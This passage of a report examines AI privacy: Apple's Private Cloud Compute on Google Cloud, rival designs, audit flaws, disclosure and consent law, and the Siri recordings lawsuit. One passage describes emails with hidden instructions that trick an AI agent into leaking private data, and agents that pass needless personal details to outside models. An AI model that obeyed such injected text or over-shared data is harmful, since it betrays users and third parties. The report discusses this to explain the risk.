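| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run it | A company shows researchers one program and runs another |

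To meet the third requirement, Apple left out the remote shell, the usual tool for running commands on a distant server. It also left out general-purpose logging, so only records that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the server.

Non-targetability matters because Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might extract data from a running server. Suppose such an attacker controlled one server in 10,000, and each phone encrypted its request to ten servers. The attacker could decrypt at most one request in 1,000 and could not choose whose. To single out a victim by IP address, they would have to take over both the relay and the load balancer. Non-targetability does little for a person whose request reaches the compromised server, but it helps protect a journalist or politician whom someone wants to spy on.

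### PCC moves into Google's data centres

PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips, in data centres under Apple's control. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of the most demanding requests would run on Google Cloud. The five requirements stayed the same, but Apple now had to meet them with other companies' hardware:

- Intel processors with TDX, a technology that isolates a virtual machine from the computer hosting it
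- NVIDIA graphics chips, which run the AI models and have their own confidential computing protection
- Google's Titan chip, which helps verify the machine as it starts.

Google's account of the project, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, adds that the two companies developed open-source software for the host computers so that outsiders could inspect that layer too (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

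Every attestation depends on a root of trust, usually a chip with a secret key built in. Anyone who obtained that key could forge attestations for software. Apple therefore requires at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, for any component that could leak users' data if compromised. A stolen Intel key, for example, should not be enough on its own. Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. Like the software log, it is append-only, so nobody should be able to add a tampered machine and then erase the record.

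These precautions go well beyond renting a secure server, but Google still operates the data centres. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, asking what happens if a government makes a demand that binds Google and not Apple. If PCC works as described, Google has no readable requests to hand over. It also cannot install altered software on its own, because Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. A government could still seek access to the machines. The companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions were involved, so users could not tell which governments might be able to seek that access.

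Apple also acknowledged that the protections were incomplete at launch. It wrote that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview, but did not list what was missing. By early December 2026, months after iOS 27 was released, Apple appears not to have announced that this work was finished. It may have finished the work without announcing it, but people who used Siri AI in October had no public confirmation that the protections were complete.

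The updated security guide that Apple promised for "later this year" does not seem to have appeared either. ConductAtlas' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide*, an automated record of the guide, shows a version from 14 August that was still current on 21 October. The passages it quotes do not mention Google's hardware, and ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) rates the August change as low in importance. The automated tracker could have missed a new chapter published at another address, and Apple still has a few weeks to keep its promise. Until then, researchers have much less information about the Google servers than about Apple's own.

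### Google's and WhatsApp's versions

Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025, so that AI could summarise encrypted messages without Meta being able to read them. Google launched Private AI Compute that November. Both systems resemble Apple's PCC. sysdesign-wiki's *Meta — Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) lists five requirements for Meta's system, four of which have almost the same names as Apple's. The fifth, "confidential processing", means no other system can see the data in transit or in use.

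| | Apple's PCC | Google's Private AI Compute | WhatsApp's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple chips, or Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips in Google Cloud | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | AMD processors and NVIDIA chips |
| What the device checks | The server's attestation, against a public log | At launch, a key that Google gives only to servers it has approved | The server's attestation, against an outside company's log |
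| Who hides the IP address | An outside company | Cloudflare and Fastly | Fastly |
| After the answer | Deletes the data | Deletes the data when the session ends, but Google plans a lasting memory | Deletes the data |

The most important difference is who checks the attestation. On WhatsApp, the user's device checks it, as Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains. Cloudflare maintains the log of approved software, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), so Meta does not control it alone.

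In Google's launch design, the phone checked that the server could use a particular secret key, rather than comparing the server's software with a public log. Google's internal systems made the key available only after checking the attestation, so users had to trust those systems to check Google's own servers. Anderson and colleagues conclude that this gives strong protection against a rogue employee, but that user data could still be exposed if Google, "as a whole organization, decides to do so". Google could, for instance, use its central control system to approve an altered server that sent a copy of each request elsewhere.

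Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the technical brief from the launch, says users' data is not available to anyone else, "including Google". This fairly describes how the system normally works, but many readers would take it to mean that Google cannot get the data, and Google's own auditors had found that it could.

The auditors also considered some power of this kind unavoidable, because whoever builds the chips can add a hidden channel for extracting data. The same reasoning applies to Apple's chips, and no software log would reveal such a channel. Apple has less freedom with software, because it would have to enter a malicious version in a public log before phones would accept it.

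Google has since moved closer to Apple's approach. At launch it published checksums of its server software, which let outsiders see that a program had changed but not what it did. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google has published a tamper-proof record of the software and the results of an independent audit. Devices will be able to verify that the software is authentic and unaltered before they send personal data.

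Google plans to give up stateless computation. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced a lasting memory that would let an assistant keep its context across devices. The data would stay encrypted in the cloud, with the keys only on the user's devices. When the model needed the memory, the device would connect to a protected server, which would briefly decrypt the data, process it, save anything new and encrypt it again.

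If this memory works as intended, Google still won't be able to read the stored data, but a failure would do more harm. An attacker who breaks into a stateless server gets the requests it is handling at the time, whereas one who breaks into a server using this memory could get years of information about a person. Anyone who accepted Private AI Compute because it retained nothing would have good reason to expect to be asked for consent again.

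### What auditors and attackers have found

Two security companies examined Private Processing for Meta. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on it, according to CyberInsider, and Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 findings across the two reviews. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports 28 of them, including eight of high severity, meaning they could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees. According to CyberInsider, Meta fixed most of the 28 before launch.

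One of the serious flaws was that the attestation lacked "freshness", meaning that a device could not tell whether the server had produced it for the current connection. An attacker might therefore be able to reuse a genuine attestation from an earlier connection. A less serious flaw concerned changes of encryption keys. If a company can give one user a unique key, it can recognise that user's requests even when a relay hides the IP address.

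*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) advises developers never to trust data outside the attestation's measurement. A program may have the right checksum and still behave badly if it loads a settings file that the checksum does not cover.

Apple's PCC had a related weakness. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by a researcher at the security company Sentry, describes a flaw in the program that sets up a PCC server as it starts. The program could unpack a file without properly checking where it would end up or, in some cases, whether its contents were as expected. The researcher used this flaw to write files with full administrator rights and redirect the server's telemetry to another machine. Apple paid a $150,000 reward.

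The attack needed control over the server's settings, and the researcher carried it out on a simulated server, so it isn't evidence that anyone obtained users' requests. But it shows that a device can complete every check Apple specifies and still rely on a server with a serious fault. The researcher found the fault with tools Apple provides for that purpose, which supports the case for verifiable transparency.

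The number of known flaws is a poor basis for ranking the three systems, because reviewers find more flaws when they have more time and access. Google's auditors spent 100 person-days on its system and rated their most notable findings as low risk or hard to exploit. But their review excluded the AMD hardware protection and the phone apps. They checked that crashes did not save users' data by watching Google staff demonstrate this over a shared screen. They could not verify that only the three programs Google named handled readable data.

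The same review found that the size and timing of requests could give clues to an observer on the network, as with other encrypted traffic. Google did not pad requests and answers to disguise their length, and that length could help someone who already suspected what a message contained.

Apple commissions a narrower independent audit of how it prepares and verifies PCC servers, and publishes the results every quarter. The latest report on its July 2026 page covers the year to 30 April, before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud. The auditor gives no assurance about Apple's AI services themselves.

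All these systems also depend on chips that skilled people can attack. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing or patterns of memory use. Someone with physical access to the machine may also be able to tamper with the hardware. InfoQ (2025) quotes a commenter who points to research papers on attacking such chips, and to the risk that a manufacturer could share access because it holds the keys. A forum comment is weak evidence, but Apple plans for the same danger. On Google Cloud, it requires the surrounding software to be open to inspection rather than relying only on the chips' isolation.

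### When the device-or-cloud question still matters

If a server works as Apple describes, there is much less difference between processing data on the device and in the cloud. The patient probably cares where her hospital file is only because she wants nobody else to read it, keep it or use it for something new. An ordinary cloud company can only promise this, whereas a PCC server has technical limits that outsiders can test, as researchers did by sending it custom requests. For a summary that appears on her screen and goes nowhere else, she might sensibly accept a small risk in return for a much better model.

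The cryptographer Matthew Green argues that an agent is different because it has to communicate with others to do its job. His post *The future of Siri*, published on Cryptography Engineering the day after Apple's June announcement, accepts that the expanded PCC is probably good enough to keep Apple and Google from reading people's data, but considers the company running the model only a small part of the problem.

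In Green's example, an agent arranges a business dinner for six. It reads the user's messages to find out when the guests are free and what they can eat, and finds that Mike is allergic to Szechuan peppercorns. All of this can happen privately, but the agent then has to find a restaurant, book a table and send invitations. Any search engine or public chatbot it consults receives whatever the agent puts in the query.

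A careful AI agent booking a dinner might ask only for a table for six on a certain evening at a restaurant that can leave out peppercorns. A less careful one might send thirty facts about the guests to a more powerful public model, because that is an efficient way to get a good answer. The agent might also see in the user's messages that someone is having an affair, and the user has to hope the agent leaves that out. Attestation can confirm which software is running, but not that the model will withhold private information.

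Green worries that three groups could benefit. A company that designs the agent and also runs the search engine could learn a lot from the queries and use it for advertising. Strangers could send an email with hidden instructions that trick the agent into giving away private data. Governments could require agents to report suspected crimes. The first and third worries are arguments about incentives and powers, without evidence that any company has built such an agent. The second has more support, since OpenAI had just introduced a mode that stops ChatGPT from searching the web because of the risk of leaks. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) also quotes the security researcher Natalie Shapira, who says autonomous agents "significantly expand the attack surface" for these tricks.

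However, Green's argument also applies to local processing, so it is not a reason to prefer it. An agent running entirely on the phone would have to send a similar query to find the same restaurant, and a malicious email could trick it in the same way. For agents, knowing where the model runs is not enough, because the disclosures that matter may come later, when the agent acts.

This makes consent harder to interpret. Google promises in its technical brief that no data leaves the protected system "without explicit user intent or action". A person who asks an agent to arrange dinner has shown an intent to book a table, but not to tell a search company about Mike. The agent could show her each query before sending it, which would be a better point-of-use notice than a general warning about the cloud. But if it made twenty queries, she would probably stop reading them, and Mike would still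 have no say.

The phone checks the attestation automatically, using software that Apple also wrote, and users have no practical way to repeat the check. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher whom Sullivan interviewed, says that consumers "often lack the expertise to inspect code", but that Apple's openness at least helps others test its claims, which gives people a better reason for trust than a company's word, provided that enough qualified researchers keep examining the system.

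People also need to know which requests get the protection. The WhatsApp message Magid dictated to Siri went to servers outside PCC, and the features behind Apple's Google Cloud prompt apparently don't use PCC either. Someone who has heard that Apple's cloud is private could easily assume both are protected.

Where data is processed can also matter in itself, especially to organisations. *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a post on Apple's developer forum, asks how to find out where PCC processed a given request, and whether apps for regulated businesses can keep data in a particular region. The thread shows no reply. A hospital that has promised to keep patient records in one country needs to know where PCC would process them before it can use the service, even if the servers protect the text well. It would not need this information if the model ran on the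 device.

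## What the law requires companies to disclose

Most privacy laws require companies to explain who receives personal data and why, but their rules focus much less on whether an AI model runs on the device or on a server. Phone users depend on these required disclosures because they lack the bargaining power of a hospital, which can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier states where it will process patient records.

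A hypothetical notes app is sold in the European Union, California, China and South Korea, through a local company in each. Version 3 summarises notes on the phone, and its app store page includes the promise that "your notes stay on your device". In March, version 4 starts sending a note's text to an AI provider in Singapore whenever the user presses "Summarise". The provider returns a summary, deletes the text and uses it for nothing else.

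### What the maker must tell Europeans

Most of the maker's duties in Europe come from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Someone who keeps private notes about her friends does not have to comply with it, but a company that provides the means of keeping them does. The GDPR also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, even if the services are free. If the notes never left the phone under version 3, the maker was arguably not processing them, and most of its duties begin with version 4.

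Article 5 sets the principles, including that companies must use personal data transparently and collect no more than they need. Article 12 requires them to explain themselves in clear and plain language that people can easily find. Article 13, headed *Information to be provided where personal data are collected*, lists what a company must tell people at the time it obtains their data. The list includes:

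- who the company is and how to contact it
- the purposes of the processing and its legal basis
- the recipients of the data, or the categories of recipients
- any plan to transfer the data outside the EU, and what will protect it there
- how long the company will keep it, or how it decides.

Article 4 of the regulation defines "recipient" to include anyone to whom a company discloses the data, "whether a third party or not". The Singapore provider is therefore a recipient even though it works only on the maker's instructions. The maker must disclose the transfer to Singapore, but it may describe the provider by category, for example as an "AI service provider".

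The list does not include whether a model runs on the device or on a server. If version 4 sent the notes to the maker's own server in Dublin, the maker would have no outside recipient or transfer abroad to disclose. It would still have to state that it collects the text of notes to summarise them. An attentive reader could work out from this that the text leaves her phone, but the maker would not have to say so explicitly.

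Europe's privacy regulators filled some of the gaps with guidelines issued in 2018. The guidelines advise companies to name the countries that will receive data, and to avoid words such as "may" and "might" unless they can show why vagueness is unavoidable. "May use cloud services" would be a poor description of version 4, which sends every summarised note to Singapore. The maker of an app with hybrid routing has more reason to write "may", but could still state plainly that any note might go to a server.

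Under the guidelines, a company that plans to add new categories of recipients or start sending data abroad should tell people well in advance. Version 4 makes both changes. The regulators consider it unfair merely to tell users to check the policy regularly, which is the practice Nissenbaum described.

### When the maker needs consent

The maker owes the user the information in Article 13 whether or not it asks for her consent. Consent is only one of six legal bases for processing personal data under the GDPR. The maker could argue instead that it has to process the note to perform its contract with the user, who asked for a summary. It could also rely on its legitimate interests, if these outweigh the user's, and she would then have a right to object. Under either basis, it could lawfully send the note without asking her.

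If the maker relies on consent, it must meet a demanding standard. The *General provisions* define consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the person's wishes, made through a statement or clear action. Under Article 7, the maker must be able to prove that it obtained consent, keep the request separate from other matters and make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Whether consent is freely given depends partly on whether the maker demands it for something the service does not need. Samsung appeared to require users to accept AI training before they could sync health data, which would have been hard to defend.

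According to the GDPR's introductory recitals, a person giving informed consent should know at least who controls the data and for what purposes. European regulators add other items, such as the type of data and the right to withdraw, but they do not require a consent request to name companies that only process data on the controller's behalf. The maker could therefore obtain valid consent without mentioning the Singapore provider on the consent screen, provided that it gives the information about recipients elsewhere. Faden and Beauchamp would ask whether the user understood whom she was authorising, but her consent can be valid under the GDPR even if she did not.

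Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health information unless an exception applies, and for a consumer notes app the most likely exception is explicit consent. The app's maker cannot easily tell which notes mention an illness without reading them. It could ask every user for consent before their first summary or, in line with Solove's duty to match consent to the risk, ask only about notes that seem to concern health.

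A user's notes may also describe other people. Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a company that obtains someone's data indirectly normally has to inform that person within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The company behind a notes app could plausibly claim this exception for a friend whom the user mentions by first name, and the friend would probably never learn that the data was processed in Singapore.

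### Design choices and hired processors

The GDPR also limits what the maker may do with the notes, however well it informs people. Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into their products and, by default, to process only the data necessary for each purpose. A recital says that companies should process personal data only if they could not reasonably achieve their purpose without it.

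The European Parliament's complaint about features that use the cloud unnecessarily therefore has a counterpart in the law. If a recent phone can summarise a short note well, a user could argue that sending the note to Singapore is unnecessary, particularly as version 3 summarised notes locally. The maker could answer that the new summaries are better or that older phones need the server. Article 25 takes cost and the state of technology into account, so it does not require companies to process data on the device whenever they can.

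Article 28 governs the contract with the Singapore provider, which is a "processor" because it handles the data on the maker's behalf. The provider must follow the maker's documented instructions, including those about transfers abroad. It may hire subprocessors only with the maker's authorisation. If that authorisation is general, the provider must tell the maker about each new subprocessor in advance so that the maker can object. If the provider uses the notes for its own purposes, such as training its models, it becomes responsible for that use and needs its own legal basis.

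If a clinic buys the app for its staff, however, the maker becomes the clinic's processor and the Singapore company becomes a subprocessor. The maker has to tell the clinic about the Singapore company, and the clinic has to inform its patients and employees. Microsoft follows the same pattern when it tells administrators about Anthropic. Everyone can comply with the law even if the only information available to the employee who presses "Summarise" is a general privacy policy.

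### Reading from the phone and writing to it

Article 5(3) of the EU's older ePrivacy Directive requires a company to get a user's informed consent before storing information on her device or accessing information already there. Consent is not required for technical steps needed solely to transmit a communication, or for storage or access that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested. The rule covers any information, personal or not, though people know it mainly from cookie banners.

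Version 4 reads a note stored on the phone and uploads it. The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, would probably treat this as access. The user requests a service when she taps "Summarise", so the maker has a good claim to the exception. The claim would be much weaker if the app uploaded all her notes overnight to prepare summaries she had not requested. Even after a tap, she could ask whether the upload was strictly necessary, since the phone had summarised the same note itself in February.

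In its guidelines on Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the European Data Protection Board treats sending a result to a server as access to information on the device, even when the software processes the data locally and sends nothing else. On that view, a mail app that labels a message "health, urgent" on the phone and sends its maker only the label still needs consent or an exception, even if the feature is described as "on-device AI".

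### Does installing a local model need consent?

Chrome has downloaded a 4 GB model to users' devices without users requesting it. On That Privacy Guy, Hanff argues that Google plainly broke Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, because the file was stored on users' equipment without their consent and isn't strictly necessary for any service they requested, as Chrome works without it.

Google has responded to journalists but not to a court, and its responses suggest a legal defence. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the model powers "important security capabilities like scam detection" (quoted in PPC Land, 2026). PPC Land also notes that, under Chrome's terms, Google's services include downloadable software that sometimes updates automatically. Google could argue that a person who installs a browser requests a safe and current one, and that the model is a component like any other. It could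 add that browsers could not promptly install urgent security fixes if every new file needed consent.

The terms of service are the weakest part of this defence. Consent has to be specific and given separately from other matters, and a clause about automatic updates does not mention a large AI model. An "off" switch doesn't establish consent either, because failing to opt out is not agreement.

The argument about security fixes is better, but it works more as a criticism of the law than as evidence that Google complied. EU governments wanted a planned ePrivacy Regulation to exempt security updates if users knew about each update and could postpone it. The Commission abandoned that regulation in 2025, so Article 5(3) still has no such exception. Browser makers install updates anyway, and regulators have shown little interest in stopping them.

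Whether the download needs consent depends largely on what the model is for. Scam detection protects users while they browse, so Google can at least argue that it is part of the service they requested. "Help me write" is optional, and Google could download the model when users first choose that feature, as Hanff proposes. Because one file serves both purposes, Google would need to show that scam detection alone justifies the download. Hanff has the better argument on the wording of Article 5(3), and PPC Land sees support for it in a German court's 2025 ruling on Google Tag Manager.

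Hanff's arguments under the GDPR are less convincing. The model file contains nothing about the user. Hanff points out that Chrome also profiled the computer's graphics chip and memory to decide whether it could run the model, and calls that profile personal data. But the evidence is a file on the Mac, which doesn't show that Google received the profile.

Hanff also accuses Google of deceptive design, because the "AI Mode" button sends text to Google without saying so on its label. The guidelines Hanff cites concern social media platforms, so they apply to a browser only by analogy, but the underlying duty of fairness still applies. Google could easily name the destination on the label.

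Applied strictly, Article 5(3) may require a company to get consent before installing a model that would keep the user's text on her computer, but not before sending the text to a server when she presses a button. The company could easily meet the consent requirement by asking once before a large download, but if it wants to avoid another prompt, it has a small incentive to choose the cloud.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus that would move Article 5(3) into the GDPR where personal data is involved and add an exception for keeping the device or a requested service secure. A model file without personal data might remain under the current Article 5(3). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that the proposal still had to go through the legislative process.

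### What the EU's AI Act adds

Article 50 of the AI Act sets four transparency duties, none of which covers where AI processes data. Providers must design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks in generated or manipulated content. Organisations that use AI must inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and must label deepfakes and some published texts.

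These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, and that grace period has just ended. The same law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but an ordinary notes app is unlikely to count as high-risk.

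The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) show that little of this concerns data flows. The required notice tells people about the "artificial, non-human nature" of what they are dealing with. Separate duties to inform people under data protection law still apply. The user of version 4 may therefore be entitled to know that AI wrote her summary, but Article 50 does not require the company to tell her that the AI ran in Singapore.

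The summary probably needs a machine-readable mark. The Commission excludes internal tools that extract and structure data "but do not summarise it", which suggests that summaries are covered. Standard editing, such as correcting a comma, is exempt.

The Commission's advice on notices would nonetheless suit cloud processing well. The Commission says that a disclosure only in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI". One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, and companies should avoid repeating notices so often that people stop noticing them. Riskier settings, such as health advice or AI agents that act for the user, are likely to need reminders. A company that applied this advice to data transfers would tell the user about the transfer to Singapore beside the "Summarise" button, before she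 first pressed it.

The Commission also points to EU consumer law, which prohibits misleading statements and omissions about the main characteristics of a product. "Your notes stay on your device" is a selling point for a notes app, and after March it is false. A user who chose the app because of that claim might have a stronger complaint under consumer law than under the AI Act.

Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, affects which companies can access data on a phone. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple complains that it would have to give rival assistants direct access to users' private data as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple says it offered to introduce a protective intermediary between those assistants and the data over 18 months, and that the Commission refused. This is only Apple's account of the negotiation, but in any case, giving more assistants access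 to the phone would mean more possible recipients of their data for users to understand.

### The United States: promises, policies and wiretaps

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

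Version 4 would be in legal trouble because of the promise on its store page. Quietly editing the privacy policy would not help much. In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to permit new uses of data could be unfair or deceptive. If the maker had never mentioned where it processed notes, the FTC would have to argue that this silence misled people, which is harder when many apps use the cloud. A company that makes no promises about privacy can therefore be legally safer than one that makes a good promise and later breaks it.

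California's Consumer Privacy Act requires more of companies above certain sizes, including those that buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 residents or households. At or before collection, they must tell people what categories of data they collect, why, how long they will keep it, and whether they sell it or share it for advertising. The maker does not collect text from notes until March, so it must update this notice before version 4 starts collecting it. The law does not require companies to state in the notice whether they process data on a server or in which country.

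The act usually lets people opt out of certain uses instead of requiring consent. If the Singapore provider's contract limits it to serving the maker, the user has no right to opt out of that transfer as a sale. Where the act does require consent, accepting broad terms of use does not count. The state's regulations require consent for purposes that people would not reasonably expect. The 2020 version of the regulations also required an app that collected data from a phone for an unexpected purpose to display a "just-in-time" notice at the point of use, and gave the example of a flashlight app that collected the user's location.

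Wiretap laws are older than most privacy laws and stricter about consent. Federal law generally allows someone to intercept a communication if one party to it agrees. California's law requires everyone's consent before an outsider reads a message in transit or records a confidential conversation, and it lets people sue for $5,000 per violation. An AI company that transcribes a phone call may therefore need consent from the person at the other end, which most privacy laws don't require. These rules fit calls and live chats much better than private notes, which have no other party, or letters that have already arrived, which are no longer in transit.

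Whether an AI provider counts as an outsider or as the app maker's tool is disputed. A provider that is allowed to use the text for its own purposes looks more like an outsider, so a contract that forbids training reduces both legal and privacy risks.

### Consent to transfers in China and South Korea

China's Personal Information Protection Law requires much more specific information about transfers abroad. Before sending notes to Singapore, the maker must tell the user the provider's name and contact details, what the provider will do with the data and why, what types of data it will receive, and how she can exercise her rights against it. The maker must also obtain "separate consent", meaning agreement to this transfer specifically rather than to a bundle of terms.

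However, the law does not require consent when processing is necessary for a contract with the user. Read literally, this exception also covers transfers, so the maker could argue that summarising the note on request needs no separate consent. The maker would still have to name the provider. It may also need a standard contract, certification or a government security assessment, depending mostly on how much data it sends and how sensitive the data is.

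South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act allows companies to send personal data abroad in several ways. A company can obtain the user's separate consent after explaining what data it will transfer, when, how and to which country, who will receive the data, for what purpose and for how long, and how to refuse. Since 2023, it can also send data abroad without consent if hiring a foreign processor is necessary for its contract with the user, but it must publish the same details in its privacy policy or send them to the user directly.

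In both countries, the maker may avoid asking for consent, but it must name the provider rather than give only a category. The disclosure can still be hard to find. A Korean user could have a right to know that her data goes to Singapore, but that information could be in a policy she never opens.

### Rules made by the app stores

Apple revised its App Store rules in November 2025. Guideline 5.1.2(i) requires developers to disclose clearly where they will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first. For version 4, this rule is simpler and stricter than most of the laws. The maker cannot rely on a contract or legitimate interest instead of the user's permission, and the rule applies in every country where the maker offers the iPhone app.

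Google's rules for Android apps are more detailed about how developers must ask for consent. If people would not reasonably expect an app to collect or share personal data, the developer must explain it inside the app during normal use, immediately before requesting consent. An explanation in the privacy policy or a settings menu isn't enough. Users would surely not expect an app to send their notes to Singapore if they had read on its store page that notes stay on the device.

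Private rules can be enforced earlier than laws, because Apple can reject an update before anyone installs it, whereas a regulator usually acts long after the data has been sent. But if notes reach Singapore through the maker's own server, Apple's reviewers cannot see that step from the phone and have to rely on what the developer tells them. Georgiou and colleagues faced the same limitation with mental health apps.

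Apple's rule also does not cover processing by the developer itself. A notes app that runs its own model on its own server shares nothing with a third party, so it needs no permission under this part of the guideline. Apple and Google write these rules for other companies' apps and can change them without a legislature's approval.

### The notes app under each rule

The table assumes that the Singapore provider only produces summaries and that the maker is large enough for California's law to apply.

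| Rule | What the maker must disclose | When | To whom | Is permission needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The provider or its category, the transfer and its safeguards, the purpose and legal basis | When it obtains the note; regulators advise well before the change | The user, or a business customer such as a clinic | Usually for health details; otherwise another legal basis may do |
| ePrivacy Directive | What it will read from the phone and why, if it needs consent | Before reading it | The user | Not if strictly necessary for the summary she requested |
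| EU AI Act | That she is dealing with AI, unless obvious; a machine-readable mark in the summary | By the first interaction; in each marked output | The user and others who see the output | No |
| FTC Act | That the old promise no longer holds | Before sending notes | People who may rely on the promise | No general requirement |
| California's privacy act | Categories of data, purposes, retention, any sale or sharing | At or before collection | Californian users | Only in some cases, such as unexpected purposes |
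| China's privacy law | The provider's name and contact details, the purpose, method and types of data, her rights | Before the transfer | The user | Separate consent, unless an exception applies |
| South Korea's privacy law | The provider, country, data, timing, purpose, retention and how to refuse | Before the transfer | The user | Separate consent, or another route such as necessary outsourcing |
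| Apple's App Store rule | That personal data goes to an outside AI company | Before sharing it | The user | Yes |

None of these rules requires a company to notify users each time a feature sends data. The GDPR's wording comes close, because it requires companies to provide the information "at the time when personal data are obtained", but regulators accept a short notice with a link to the rest. They recommend just-in-time notices but don't require them. App store rules, and the separate consent required in China and South Korea, can force a company to ask before the first transfer, but a user who agrees may never be asked again.

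A single screen could meet most of the requirements in the table. The first time a user presses "Summarise" in version 4, the app could name the company in Singapore that will receive the note, explain why the note is sent there, link to the details and let the user cancel. The maker could reasonably skip the screen for later notes, because the user would already know what the button does. The maker would also have to correct the store page.

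If the maker replaced the Singapore company with another provider there in October, it would have to disclose the new company's name in China and South Korea. A European notice that referred only to "AI service providers in Singapore" would still be accurate, so a user in Dublin might not be told about the change.

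## What regulators and courts have decided

A user who was never told where her notes went can complain to a regulator or, in some countries, sue. American privacy suits are usually class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The company normally begins by asking the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then assumes the factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. A ruling that lets a suit continue therefore doesn't establish that the company did anything wrong, and companies often settle before the plaintiffs have to prove their allegations.

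Of the seven matters below, only the South Korean one produced an authority's own findings about where data went.

| Matter | Data in question | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Siri (*Lopez v. Apple*) | Accidental voice recordings | Settled without admission; final approval in September 2025 |
| Google Assistant | Accidental voice recordings | Settled without admission; preliminary approval in March 2026 |
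| Alexa | Children's voice recordings | Settled without admission; court order in July 2023 |
| DeepSeek | Chatbot prompts | Regulator's findings in April 2025 |
| Google's call centre AI (*Ambriz v. Google*) | Customer service calls | Pending |
| Otter.ai | Online meetings | Pending; main claims allowed in August 2026 |
| Gemini in Gmail (*Thele v. Google*) | Emails, chats and video calls | Dismissed in July 2026; refiled by August |

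### Siri's accidental recordings

On 26 July 2019 the Guardian reported that contractors were grading a small portion of Siri recordings for Apple. Some recordings were made by accident, when Siri mistook another noise, such as a zip, for "Hey Siri". The contractors sometimes overheard patients talking with their doctors, business deals and sex. Twelve days later, iPhone owners sued Apple under California law. They later added claims under the federal Wiretap Act and for breach of contract.

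In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Apple's Motion to Dismiss* (2021), Judge Jeffrey White of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered two of Apple's defences. Apple argued that it had not intercepted anything because it was the intended recipient of Siri's recordings. White called this meritless, since a patient talking to a doctor intends the doctor to hear, not Apple. Apple also argued that an accidental recording cannot be an intentional interception. White found that question close but sided with the device owners, who alleged that Apple knew about the accidental recordings and sent them to contractors instead of deleting them.

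Apple based its consent argument on a warning in its software licence that its services might not be "uninterrupted and error free". White ruled that this was "nowhere near specific and unambiguous enough" to inform people that Siri might switch itself on. Under the Wiretap Act, consent can be implied but must be actual, and the company has to prove it. People can also consent to only part of a practice, so agreeing to use Siri did not mean agreeing to recordings that nobody had requested.

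Another judge in the same district also declined to presume consent in a suit over data collection by Google's Chrome browser. Mealey's *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google* (2026) reports that the judge let several claims continue in June because Google had not yet shown that users agreed. The suit appears to concern Chrome's data collection in general, not its AI features.

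Judge White dismissed the Siri suit in February 2021, although he rejected Apple's main defences. The owners had relied entirely on the Guardian's article and could not show that Siri had recorded them in private. They tried again, adding details such as Siri activating in a bedroom. In a second order that September, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let most of the claims continue. The court accepted thin allegations about the contractors because only Apple knew whose recordings the contractors had heard.

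Apple then argued that users consented because Siri alerts them when it activates. White disagreed, reasoning that noticing Siri has switched itself on is not the same as agreeing to a recording, and that Siri might have started recording before anyone noticed. Such an alert is a poor point-of-use notice because it may arrive after collection has begun.

The owners' claim about advertising was much weaker than their claim about contractors. John Pappas said he had talked to his physician near his device and later saw advertisements for his condition and a branded drug. Judge White called such links "attenuated" but plausible enough for the suit to continue. Apple has since said it never made Siri data available for advertising. No trial tested either account, and advertisers have many other ways to learn about someone's illness.

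In the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), Apple agreed to pay $95 million while denying wrongdoing. It also agreed to confirm that it had deleted individual Siri recordings from before October 2019, and to publish a page explaining how people opt in to sharing recordings and what it stores if they do. According to Bloomberg Law's *Apple's $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025), Judge White approved the deal on 4 September 2025. He amended his approval later that month.

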